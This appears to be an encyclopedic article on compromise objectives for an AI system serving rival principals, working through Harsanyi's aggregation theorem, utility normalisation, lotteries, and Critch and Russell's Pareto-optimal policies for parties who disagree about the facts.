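# Compromise objectives for AI systems that serve rival parties

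## What it means for one AI to serve rival parties

A compromise objective is a single goal or decision rule that several parties give to one AI system so that it acts for all of them. The parties may be people, companies, states or other AI systems, and they may be rivals. The idea draws on social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, and bargaining theory, which studies the terms that two sides will accept when each can walk away. The parties could build the terms of a settlement into the AI system that will carry it out.

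Andrew Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two nations, allies or adversaries, that must decide whether to deploy one extremely powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what it should do, each may build its own. Critch fears that this would start an arms race, leaving each nation less time to make sure its system is safe. If they do agree, the joint system will have to compromise whenever their wishes conflict, and the nations will have to specify that compromise beforehand. Critch also gives the example of a couple who buy a household robot and give it conflicting commands. In both cases, he supposes that engineers will eventually find an adequate solution to the hard problem of making a machine serve one person faithfully.

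### Benefits, control and objective

The parties to a shared system can divide three things. One is the benefits, meaning whatever the system produces. For example, two drug companies might own a system that designs medicines and split the licence income sixty to forty. This split determines how much money each company gets, but not which medicines the system works on.

The parties can also divide control, the practical power to run, halt, copy, retrain or amend the system. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on AI risks to human survival, gives the simple example of a committee drawn from different groups, where each member has the authority to start a shutdown. The reasoning is that each group might accept some danger to the public to advance its own agenda, but a catastrophe would hurt all of them, so a committee with two groups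 has two representatives for public safety.

Finally, the parties can divide the objective that the system pursues. In *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a second version of Critch's work, Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell mention a web-based security system that several companies or nations share instead of each having their own. Suppose two nations commission such a system and tell it to minimize the expected damage to their networks, counting damage to either network equally. Neither nation receives a fixed portion of anything or has to touch the machine again, because the goal already sets how much each nation's losses count.

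Rival parties can share control of a machine without sharing its objective, or the reverse. A committee with equal votes could preside over a machine that pursues only one member's goals, or one state could own and run a machine whose objective gives half the weight to its neighbour's interests. The literature does not always separate control from objective. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* discusses how shared control could relieve the pressure to race, but its example is a shared objective, in a system designed to receive inputs that represent the beliefs and values of several users. Including a party's values in the machine's objective does not give that party the power to stop it. Critch also writes of bargaining for shared control, though his mathematics concerns the choice of what the machine will do.

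### Basic terms and an example

A principal is a party on whose behalf an AI system acts. *MPAC* (2026), a protocol for coordinating AI agents with different owners, adds to this definition that the agent must be accountable to the principal. The broader definition suits rival parties better, because a system might serve a party that cannot hold it accountable.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the principal prefers. Principals seldom know which outcome they will get, so they compare expected utilities: they multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. A policy is a complete rule for the system, which fixes what it does after every possible history of observations and actions. Critch writes the expected utility of principal *j* under a policy π as

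E_j[U_j; π] = Σ_s P_j(s; π) · U_j(s),

where *s* runs over the possible courses of events. The subscript on P matters, since each principal uses its own probabilities. The probabilities that it holds before the system has observed anything are its prior.

Suppose states A and B own a research system with a fixed supply of computing power. A mainly wants a vaccine, and B mainly wants better batteries. They consider three policies.

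| Policy | What the system does | A's expected utility | B's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | Gives all computing to the vaccine, whatever the results | 10 | 1 |
| Flexible split | Gives each project half; when one stalls, lends its half to the other until work can resume | 7 | 7 |
| Alternate years | Gives all computing to the vaccine one year and to batteries the next, whatever the results | 5 | 6 |

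A's expected utility of 7 for the flexible split might come from A's belief that the vaccine is equally likely to be fully effective, worth 10 to A, or partly effective, worth 4 (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7). Each principal's numbers rank outcomes only for that principal. A's 7 and B's 7 do not measure the same quantity, so the table does not show that the flexible split treats the two states equally.

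A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one principal more without giving another less. Alternate years fails this test, because both states do better under the flexible split. The flexible split passes, since the only way to raise A's figure is to switch to vaccine only, which lowers B's from 7 to 1. Vaccine only also passes, because any change would give A less. As Critch points out, a policy that serves one principal with no regard for the other is Pareto-optimal, yet two nations would hardly agree to it.

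The policies they might agree on depend on the disagreement point, which is what each principal expects to get if there is no agreement. (Critch uses the negotiators' term BATNA, the "best alternative to negotiated agreement".) If each state expects 4 from building its own system, B will reject vaccine only, and both can accept the flexible split. If B expected 8 from its own programme, it would reject every policy in the table. The same three policies can therefore lead to a joint system or to two competing ones, depending on what the states can do alone.

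### From merging machines to sharing one

An early form of the proposal concerned corporations rather than states. In *trade or merge?*, a message of 16 July to the SL4 mailing list, Wei Dai (2008) began with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on more agency costs, the losses that arise when a firm's managers pursue goals other than its owners'.

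Dai thought that two AIs would face the same choice and might find merging much more attractive. They would create a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Trade would have costs for as long as it continued, whereas the third AI would bring no perpetual agency costs, because its only aim would be to optimise the function its makers gave it. Each original AI would need to check once, during construction, that the third AI would optimise the agreed function. Dai supposed that this would be easier than establishing what code an existing AI runs.

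For the two states in the table, an average with equal weights gives the flexible split a score of 7 and each of the other policies 5.5, so the merged system would choose the flexible split. If A's weight rises above two thirds, the vaccine-only policy scores highest, and B would stay out because it can get 4 on its own. So even if the parties agree to use a weighted average, they still have to find weights that each of them prefers to going alone.

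Dai concluded from the argument that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent that makes all the important decisions. Minds that could not merge but could modify themselves might each adopt the same combined utility function, if a trusted third party could help verify and enforce the agreement. Dai saw that this second process might stop when only two groups remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Two rival great powers would have much the same problem finding one.

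Less than two months later, Dai (2008) corrected himself in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He had found cases in which AIs would refuse to merge into a machine that maximised a fixed weighted average, although they could have agreed on a machine that followed some other rule. He kept the idea of a merger but dropped the assumption that the merged machine must be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. He also remarked that AIs might instead represent groups because their designers had meant them to from the start.

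The 2017 papers deal with that kind of AI. In Critch and Russell's setting, the principals are individuals, companies or states that together build or otherwise obtain an "agent", which can be a robot, a corporation or a web-based AI system. The principals choose a whole policy before the agent makes any observation. Each knows what the other believes and does not wish to revise its own beliefs any further in response. The aim is a policy that is Pareto-optimal when each principal judges it by its own probabilities. The economist John Harsanyi used a theorem to recommend a fixed weighted sum of utilities for principals who share beliefs, and Critch and Russell extend the theorem to principals who do not.

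Critch said he wanted to prevent races between builders of powerful AI. He reasoned that if the parties find a joint system less attractive than separate ones, it will never be built, so there is no point asking whose values it should serve. Difficult bargaining has a similar effect, since it makes parties more likely to abandon talks and compete. An easier way to specify compromises should therefore make cooperation more likely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Critch was a research fellow, made a related argument in *New paper*, its announcement of his result. If aligning an AI (making it pursue the values its builders intend) is as hard as it looks, MIRI argued, then whose values a superintelligent AI follows matters far less than whether it follows anyone's, so developers already have strong reasons to collaborate. But developers differ widely in how hard they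 think alignment is, and MIRI hoped that formal methods for resolving disagreements would make the advantages of collaboration clearer to them.

This argument rests on incentives. Neither of the 2017 papers gives a historical case in which rivals raced because they lacked a way to write down a compromise, and states may have other reasons to build alone, such as distrust of what a partner will do later. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) repeats the case of the two nations, names the framework after reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), and tests a simple agent of this kind in a small simulated environment.

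### Rivals, populations and merging AIs

Much of the research on AI systems with several principals concerns milder conflicts than those between rival states. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) lets anyone a system affects count as a principal. It describes a system that is transparent and performs almost perfectly, yet is misaligned because it serves one group's goals at the expense of others. The neglected groups can complain that this is unfair, but they usually cannot withdraw their resources and build a competing system.

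In an office, a higher authority can settle the conflict. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants built on large language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots. The assistant considers only actions that rules on rank and confidentiality permit, and chooses the action *a* with the largest weighted sum Σ w_i U_i(a) of its users' utilities. The weights are set from outside. In one scenario, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of new models while an engineer asks to continue, and the chief executive prevails because of rank. Even conflicts that rank can settle are difficult for present systems, most of whose designers assume one dominant user. In tests of 26 models, leading ones frequently failed to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflicted.

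Rival states have no chief executive above them. *MPAC* describes this problem among independent principals who each have their own agent. No principal has authority over the others' agents, so nobody can resolve a conflict by decree. The principals must reach an agreement, fix an arbitration policy in advance or accept a common arbiter. Critch's two nations would share one agent, but they face the same difficulty before the system exists. Each can still leave and build alone, so the disagreement point matters much more for rivals than for a population with varied tastes. A set of weights may be fair by some ethical standard and still fail because one party does better without it.

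Humans who share an AI also differ from AIs that merge. The AIs in Dai's proposal can combine their utility functions, and they hand over everything they own. People cannot read out their utility functions to combine them. Critch calls it notoriously difficult to specify one explicitly, and expects that in practice the machine would have to learn it. Nations also keep their armies, treasuries and engineers after the joint system starts work. Critch and Russell concede that principals usually continue to exist in their agent's environment, and they leave the case in which principals keep some active control over the system to future work.

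That case fits the analogy with merging poorly. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on mergers of this kind, considers an AI that is corrigible, meaning that a human can shut it down or change how it functions. Such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or not corrigible in the same way. This is probably because the partner would be giving its assets to a machine whose goal an outsider could rewrite. The same power protects human principals if the machine goes wrong, but if only one of two rivals holds it, that rival could use it against the other.

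Suppose the two nations have agreed on an objective, including its weights, and the machine runs in one nation's territory, where that nation's engineers can halt, copy or retrain it. The other nation has a full share in the objective but no control over the machine. Does it have good reason to accept this arrangement instead of shared control, or would it still be safer with its own system?

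## Adding the parties' goals into one weighted sum

Two nations cannot judge whether a share in a machine's objective is enough for them until they know what form the objective would take. The simplest form is a merged utility function, a fixed weighted sum of the principals' own utility functions. For states A and B it is

U = w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B,

where w_A and w_B are the weights. The machine follows whichever policy gives U the highest expected value. Dai proposed a sum of this kind for merging AIs. The main argument for it is much older and comes from welfare economics.

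### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, studied how a person should rank social arrangements if the ranking must depend only on the preferences of society's members. His theorem applies to a shared machine if the machine's objective replaces that person's ranking.

The theorem requires each party to maximise expected utility, and the machine to do the same for the group. Harsanyi took the conditions for this from the economist Jacob Marschak. Under them, a party can rank any two prospects, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If it ranks Q between P and R, some lottery between P and R is as good to it as Q. If it likes two prospects equally, it does not care which one is the prize in a lottery. Harsanyi thought this last condition decisive because it turns a ranking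 into a scale on which the differences between prospects have a size.

The principals must also share the same probabilities, since the formula changes when they disagree about the facts. Finally, the group must respect unanimity: if every principal is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group. It follows, in the notation of Mongin (1994), that the group's utility is

u = Σ a_i u_i + b,

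where a_i is the weight of principal *i*. The constant b adds the same amount to every policy and so never affects the choice.

Requiring the machine to be indifferent whenever A and B both are would still allow a negative weight, so the machine could work against B. Harsanyi noted that ruling this out takes one more postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a stronger condition from the start: a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, but several economists have since published other proofs.

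Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses only two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. The group's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. Ann values an apple at *a* and Bob values a strawberry at *s*. The problem is to find *x*, the group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

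Two different coin tosses could decide which fruit Ann and Bob get. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, while tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry. Both are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, so the group must be indifferent too.

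The toss that treats them alike is worth 0.5*x* to the group. To value the other toss, let *w* be the group's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and let *v* be its utility when Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut. An apple for Ann alone is then worth *aw*, and a strawberry for Bob alone *sv*. So 0.5*x* = 0.5*aw* + 0.5*sv*, which gives *x* = *aw* + *sv*. The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities. Ann's weight, *w*, is how much the group's utility rises when she moves from her worst outcome to her best while Bob stays at his worst.

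Some philosophers object to treating the two tosses as equal. They accept unanimity when outcomes are certain but not when they are uncertain, since one of the tosses always leaves somebody with a coconut while the other person does well. This objection is weaker for rivals, because each will judge an agreement by what it expects to get. A more practical difficulty is that real parties do not always maximise expected utility. Harsanyi conceded this about individuals and suggested using the preferences they would have with perfect information and logic. Rival states would probably not let each other decide what those preferences are.

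### The line that touches the edge

The theorem has a simple geometric form. Each policy is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. In the vaccine and battery example, vaccine only is at (10, 1), the flexible split is at (7, 7) and alternate years is at (5, 6). A lottery between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them, so with lotteries the two states can reach every point of the triangle with these three corners. The triangle is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Critch obtains convexity by assuming that the machine can draw a random number before it acts and use it to choose one policy permanently.

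Harsanyi's premises determine how the machine ranks the points in the triangle. Unanimity makes the group's utility depend only on the pair of numbers for A and B. Because the group maximises expected utility, its value for a lottery is the average of its values for the prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The value must therefore change at a constant rate along any straight line. This is possible only if points of equal value lie on parallel straight lines, each with an equation of the form w_A·x + w_B·y = c. The best policy is the last point of the triangle that such a line touches as it slides up and to the right. With equal weights, this is (7, 7), the flexible split.

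Conversely, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum, as Critch proves for two principals. At every point on the upper right edge of a convex set, some straight line touches the set without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. Without lotteries, the set could have a dent, and a policy inside the dent could be Pareto-optimal without maximising any weighted sum.

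Critch allows one of the weights to be zero. If B's weight is zero and two policies are equally good for A, the machine may choose the one that is worse for B, which can't happen when both weights are positive.

### What the weights measure

The weights set the rate at which the machine trades one party's utility for the other's. If A's weight is two thirds and B's is one third, the machine will give up as many as two units of B's utility to gain one unit of A's. A weight of two thirds does not mean that A gets two thirds of the computing power, or of anything else. In the triangle, raising A's weight from 0.3 to 0.6 changes nothing, but raising it from 0.66 to 0.67 makes the machine switch from the flexible split to vaccine only, which cuts B's utility from 7 to 1.

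Parties that keep separate machines also need a common rate of exchange. Suppose A's machine can produce three units for B by giving up one for A, and B's machine can produce two units for A by giving up two for B. If both do so, A and B each gain one unit overall. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves that agents who cooperate without contact do not reach a Pareto-optimal outcome if they maximise different weighted sums, provided that each agent's contributions add up and the frontiers are smooth. This supports Dai's suggestion that minds unable to merge might all adopt the same combined utility function.

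Weights, even equal ones, mean little until the parties have fixed their utility scales. As Harsanyi observed, a party's choices among uncertain prospects don't determine the zero point or the unit of its scale. Suppose A multiplies all its figures by ten. It still makes the same choices, but vaccine only is now at (100, 1) and the flexible split at (70, 7). With equal weights, the averages are 50.5 and 38.5, so the machine switches to vaccine only. To undo the change, the states would have to cut A's weight relative to B's to a tenth of what it was.

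One way to fix them is range normalisation, which sets each party's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. Another is variance normalisation, which sets each party's average at 0 and rescales so that the variance, the average squared distance from that average, is 1. The two methods can lead to different policies. Suppose A cares only about preventing any use of its citizens' medical records, while B mainly wants a cure for one disease. They are considering four policies.

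| Policy | A's utility | B's utility | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic biology, without records | 10 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Disease research, with records | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Weather forecasting, without records | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Basic biology, with records | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | −1.49 |

Range normalisation leads to basic biology without the records, and variance normalisation leads to disease research using them. A's figures are all at one extreme or the other, while all but one of B's are low. Variance normalisation therefore shrinks A's objection relative to B's hope of a cure.

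MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, tentatively prefer variance normalisation. They want each side to have an "equal say", though they mainly study a problem with the same mathematics, in which one person is unsure which moral theory is right. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. Range normalisation makes a single lie count as much as the difference between those two extremes, so Sophie must refuse to lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. They find this incredible. But a state with one red line might object that variance normalisation gives it less than an equal say.

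Variance also depends on which policies are on the list. If the two states add a second, nearly identical version of disease research with records, variance normalisation switches to basic biology without records, while range normalisation gives the same answer as before. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a blog post comparing such methods, also lists variance normalisation as affected by duplicates and range normalisation as unaffected. MacAskill and his co-authors would average over all the choices the decision-maker might ever face, using probabilities fixed in advance, so that the result doesn't depend on a particular list. Two states would first have to agree on those probabilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by another participant in this research, says the search for a principled way to normalise each function separately had "in a certain sense" failed.

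A more serious problem for rivals is that a weighted sum can leave one party worse off than it would be without an agreement. In a small game Treutlein describes, both players get 0 without a compromise. After variance normalisation, the outcome with the highest sum gives player 1 a utility of −1 and player 2 a utility of 3, so player 1 would do better to stay out. This can happen when a method uses only the shape of each party's utility function and doesn't account for what the parties would get without an agreement. Treutlein recommends choosing an acceptable outcome first and working out the weights from it, which makes the weights a matter for bargaining.

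### Paperclips and staples

In some conflicts, no fixed weights work. In Dai's example, one AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

Suppose a merged machine would have a 95% chance of success with paperclips and a 94% chance with staples. With equal weights, paperclips score 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 and staples score 0.5 × 0.94 = 0.47, so the machine will always pursue paperclips. The paperclip AI can expect 0.95 from the merger and the staple AI can expect nothing. If the staple AI knows these chances beforehand, it will refuse to merge.

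Changing the weights only changes which AI refuses. The machine makes paperclips if the paperclip AI's weight is above about 0.497 and staples if it is below. Rescaling the utilities does not help either, because both already run from 0 to 1.

Both AIs could accept a coin toss in which the machine pursues paperclips after heads and staples after tails. The paperclip AI's expected utility would be 0.475 and the staple AI's 0.47. Dai thought that each AI should insist on a chance of success close to 50%. That threshold is reasonable for evenly matched AIs that would lose little by fighting. If a war would leave each with an expected utility of 0.3, either AI would gain from any lottery that gave its goal more than about a 32% chance of being selected.

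The machine has to toss the coin only once, at the start. If it tossed a coin every morning and made the winning item until evening, roughly half the universe would end up as paperclips and half as staples, and neither AI would reach 60%. Critch's assumption about random numbers avoids this because his machine never returns to the policy that lost the draw.

The AIs could also hold a lottery over the weights. Heads might give paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4, and tails the reverse. At first this works like the simple coin toss, since the machine makes paperclips after heads and staples after tails. But if paperclips became impossible after heads, the machine would switch to staples, which a machine with only the paperclip goal would have no reason to do.

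### Why the agreement must specify the lottery

A machine that maximises the merged utility function has no reason to choose the lottery. If *p* is the chance of paperclips, the lottery scores 0.475*p* + 0.47(1 − *p*). This is a weighted average of the two goals' scores, so it can never exceed the higher one. A fair coin gives 0.4725, which is less than the 0.475 the machine gets by just making paperclips. If the weights make both goals score the same, every lottery between them gets that score too. The machine is then indifferent, and has no reason to toss a coin or to make sure that the coin is fair.

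The merged machine therefore needs another rule, as Dai recognised. The parties can write the lottery and its odds into the policy and hold the draw before the machine starts maximising. If they left the draw to a machine with equal weights, a coin that always landed heads would give it a higher score on its own objective.

Economists had encountered the same structure much earlier as a question of fairness. Diamond (1967) objected to how Harsanyi's formula treats lotteries in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article. If two people want a benefit that only one can have, and society is indifferent about which of them gets it, Harsanyi's premises imply that society must also be indifferent between giving it to one of them outright and tossing a coin. Diamond held that the coin toss is better because it gives both people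 a chance.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk classify this objection, and later work by the economists Epstein and Segal, as rejecting the axiom of Independence. Under that axiom, if one prospect is better than another, it remains better after the same chance of some third prospect is added to both. A rule that breaks the axiom can favour the lottery. One such rule scores each policy by the lower of the two parties' expected utilities. Under this rule, serving only one of Dai's AIs scores 0, while a fair coin toss scores 0.47. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support such a rule, so anyone who proposes one needs a separate argument for it.

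A defender of Harsanyi can answer that the utilities in Diamond's case are incomplete, because people may mind losing less when they had a fair chance. If the winner's utility is 1 and the loser of a fair toss still gets 0.1, the toss totals 1.1, compared with 1 for an outright gift. The weighted sum then favours the toss without violating Independence. States may well care about procedure in this way. But this reply does not solve the problem for Dai's AIs, which care only about paperclips and staples and would each still insist on a lottery.

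Another reply is that a group that preferred tossing a coin would never stop tossing it. After the coin landed heads, the group could either give the benefit to the winner or toss again, and by its own standard a new toss would be better. To avoid this, the group has to treat the earlier toss as settling the matter. A policy can do this easily, because its instructions can depend on the result of the toss.

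Rivals can agree to a lottery without settling the dispute about fairness. Diamond needed society as a whole to prefer the coin toss, whereas each of Dai's AIs only has to prefer it to having no agreement. The staple AI does if it compares the coin toss's 0.47 with the 0.3 it expects from a war. Each AI can therefore accept the lottery while satisfying Independence in its own choices.

### A flat edge in the frontier

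Less extreme compromises can run into the same difficulty as the paperclip case. In the triangle, if A's weight is exactly two thirds, vaccine only and the flexible split both score 7, and so does every lottery between them. The machine might then choose vaccine only, which gives B 1, although B could get 4 by building its own system. Critch admits that weights determine only a "facet", a flat stretch of the frontier such as the edge between these two options, and that some points on it may leave a principal worse off than no agreement.

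A lottery with a one-third chance of the vaccine-only outcome gives A an expected utility of 8 and B an expected utility of 5. Both states would prefer this to building alone, but no weights make it the machine's only best choice. At any weight other than two thirds, the machine picks a corner of the triangle, and at two thirds it is indifferent between all points on the edge.

Critch suggests a small change to the principals' utility functions that would curve the frontier, so that a straight line would touch it at only one point. He expects the loss of utility to be tiny and leaves the form of the change to later work. In this example, changing the utilities that the states assign to the outcomes would not be enough, because three policies and the lotteries between them never produce an achievable set with a curved edge.

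The adjustment would have to depend on the odds of the lottery. For example, the states could subtract 0.01 × (*p* − 1/3)² from the machine's score, where *p* is the chance of vaccine only. With A's weight at two thirds, the score would then be highest at *p* = 1/3. But to write that formula, the states must already have agreed on odds of one in three, so they could put the lottery into the agreement instead.

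## When the parties disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem requires the principals to assign the same probabilities to events, and rivals often do not. Two governments may agree on how much damage a cyberattack would do and still disagree about where the next one will come from. Mongin showed in 1995 that the theorem fails when people hold different beliefs, as *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) recounts. By Critch's 2017 result, a Pareto-optimal system in that case gives more weight, as observations arrive, to the principal whose prior predicted them better.

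Critch and Russell compare this to settling a bet. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important decision on the answer, but they might still bet $100 on it. Whoever holds the money then has to find out the year to know whom to pay.

### A bet over a cake

In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice, the whole cake to Bob, or half to each. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares what colour it is. The cake will be either red or green. Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They know each other's beliefs, and they must choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

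If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own probabilities, they then expect

Alice: 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27,

Bob: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.

Both prefer this policy to an even split, although one of them will end up with no cake. The advantage comes entirely from their disagreement. If both thought that red had probability *q*, Alice would expect 30*q* and Bob 30(1 − *q*), for a total of 30, whereas an even split gives them a total of 40. The disagreement also has to be large. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, each would expect 18 from the bet and prefer to split the cake. With these utilities, the bet is better for both only if each is more than two thirds sure.

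Critch told Filan (2020) in a podcast interview that he does not mean the result as a recommendation and thinks many bad outcomes could follow from it. He values Pareto-optimality because it makes a deal more likely. A mediator seldom knows exactly what each party could get without a deal, so a plan that misses a possible gain may needlessly give one party less than that. For example, if Alice and Bob could each get 22 without an agreement, both would reject the even split and accept the bet. Whether a compromise should take advantage of conflicting beliefs is a separate question, and Mongin regarded some agreements of this kind as "spurious unanimity".

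### Why fixed weights fail

Suppose the robot sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum, with weight *r* for Alice and 1 − *r* for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and cutting it in half scores 20. These scores are the same whether the cake is red or green.

| Alice's weight *r* | The robot's best choice | Alice expects | Bob expects |
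|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Whole cake to Bob, or half each | 0 to 20 | 20 to 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Half each | 20 | 20 |
| Exactly 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice, or half each | 20 to 30 | 0 to 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Whole cake to Alice | 30 | 0 |

At every weight, at least one of them expects 20 or less, compared with 27 from the bet. The robot could use the colour to break the ties at one third and two thirds. With *r* at one third, it might cut a red cake in half and give a green one to Bob. Alice would then expect 18 and Bob 29. The best tie-breaking rule for Alice is to cut the cake every time, which gives her 20. (The proofs in both 2017 papers make a small error here by attaching the figure of 20 to the rule that always gives Bob the whole cake, but the conclusion still holds.) At one half, the two whole-cake options tie at 15, but the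 robot chooses neither because cutting the cake scores 20.

This is compatible with the geometric result that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. That result applies the weights before the robot sees the cake, to the utilities that Alice and Bob each expect under their own probabilities. With equal weights, the bet scores 0.5 × 27 + 0.5 × 27 = 27 and the even split scores 20. The bet is the best policy for any initial weight on Alice between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 0.18 and 0.82. But a robot that applies equal weights again after seeing the cake will abandon the bet and cut the cake in half. To carry out the bet, it must favour Alice after red and Bob after green.

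### Modelling each party's view

To cover longer tasks, Critch and Russell describe each principal's view as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a model of repeated choice in which the system cannot see the state of the world directly. At each step, the system receives an observation that depends on the current state, and then acts. The state and the action together set the probabilities for the next state. Principal *j*'s view is

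D_j = (S_j, A, T_j, U_j, O, Ω_j, n).

S_j is the set of possible states, T_j gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and Ω_j gives the probability of each observation in each state. The principal's beliefs also include probabilities for the first state. U_j is the principal's utility function, A is the set of actions, O is the set of possible observations, and *n* is the number of steps.

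The principals must agree on A, O and *n*, so that the same policy makes sense to both, but they can disagree about everything else. Two nations could agree on what a security system's sensors may record and what it may do in response, even if one nation's model includes a sabotage programme that the other does not believe exists. Each utility function applies to the whole course of events, so a nation can care about whether a ceasefire holds throughout as well as about the final result.

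In Critch and Russell's version of the cake example, Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's actual colour, which is part of the first state. In Critch's earlier version, they agree about the cake but disagree about the tint the robot's sensors will show, which is part of Ω. The result is the same because the bet depends only on how well each of them predicts what the robot observes.

Critch then combines the two POMDPs into one. Imagine tossing a weighted coin before the system starts, which picks Alice with probability w_A and Bob with probability w_B. If it picks Alice, the world works as Alice believes and the system's payoff is Alice's utility. If it picks Bob, the world works as Bob believes and the payoff is Bob's utility. The system never sees the coin. Its expected payoff from a policy π is therefore

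w_A · E_A[U_A; π] + w_B · E_B[U_B; π].

A Pareto-optimal policy maximises this sum for some pair of weights. The problem of serving two principals who disagree thus becomes a single POMDP, to which engineers can apply ordinary planning methods.

The coin is a mathematical fiction that, oddly, ties a claim about facts to a claim about values. In this combined model, either Alice is right about the world and the system ought to pursue her goals, or Bob is right and it ought to pursue his. Critch notes that philosophers often consider mixing "is" and "ought" a mistake. He also speculates that a person whose mind worked roughly this way might experience a shift of weight from one set of goals to the other as finding the answer to a moral question.

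### The rule and its proof

Critch's theorem states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some initial weights, it chooses an action *a* after every history *h* that maximises

w_A · P_A(o | do(a_past)) · E_A[U_A | h, a] + w_B · P_B(o | do(a_past)) · E_B[U_B | h, a].

Here *o* is all the observations so far, and a_past is the system's earlier actions. P_A(o | do(a_past)) is the probability of those observations under Alice's model, supposing that the system took those actions. The "do" means that principals gain or lose weight only for predicting the observations, not for predicting what the system would choose. E_A[U_A | h, a] is Alice's expected utility if the system takes action *a* now and follows the policy afterwards, calculated using her own beliefs, updated on the history *h*.

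The proof has five steps.

1. By the geometric result, which holds even when beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises w_A · E_A[U_A; π] + w_B · E_B[U_B; π] for some weights.
2. This sum is the expected payoff in the combined POMDP, so the policy is also an optimal policy for that POMDP.
3. By a standard principle due to the mathematician Richard Bellman, an optimal policy for a single POMDP chooses the action with the highest expected payoff after each history that can occur, given that its later choices will follow the same principle.
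4. The system does not know how the coin landed, so this expected payoff is an average of Alice's expectation and Bob's. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the weight on Alice's as w_A · P_A(o | do(a_past)) divided by the sum of that product and the matching product for Bob.
5. The divisor is the same for every action, so removing it does not change which action is best. This leaves the formula in the theorem. Each step also works in reverse, which proves the "if" part.

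In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, giving 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, splitting it equally scores 10, and giving Bob the whole cake scores 1.5. Dividing the two weights by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1. If the cake is green, Alice's and Bob's figures are swapped, so the robot carries out the bet.

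If the principals share the same beliefs, they give every series of observations the same probability. P_A and P_B are then equal and drop out, so the system follows Harsanyi's rule and maximises the expected value of w_A · U_A + w_B · U_B with weights that never change.

Suppose instead that two states want the same vaccine and have the same utility function, but disagree about which candidate will work. The formula then reduces to the expected utility of a single decision-maker who started out unsure which state's model was right. The shifting weights amount to ordinary learning, and neither state gives up anything it values. A party loses influence over goals only when the parties differ in both beliefs and goals.

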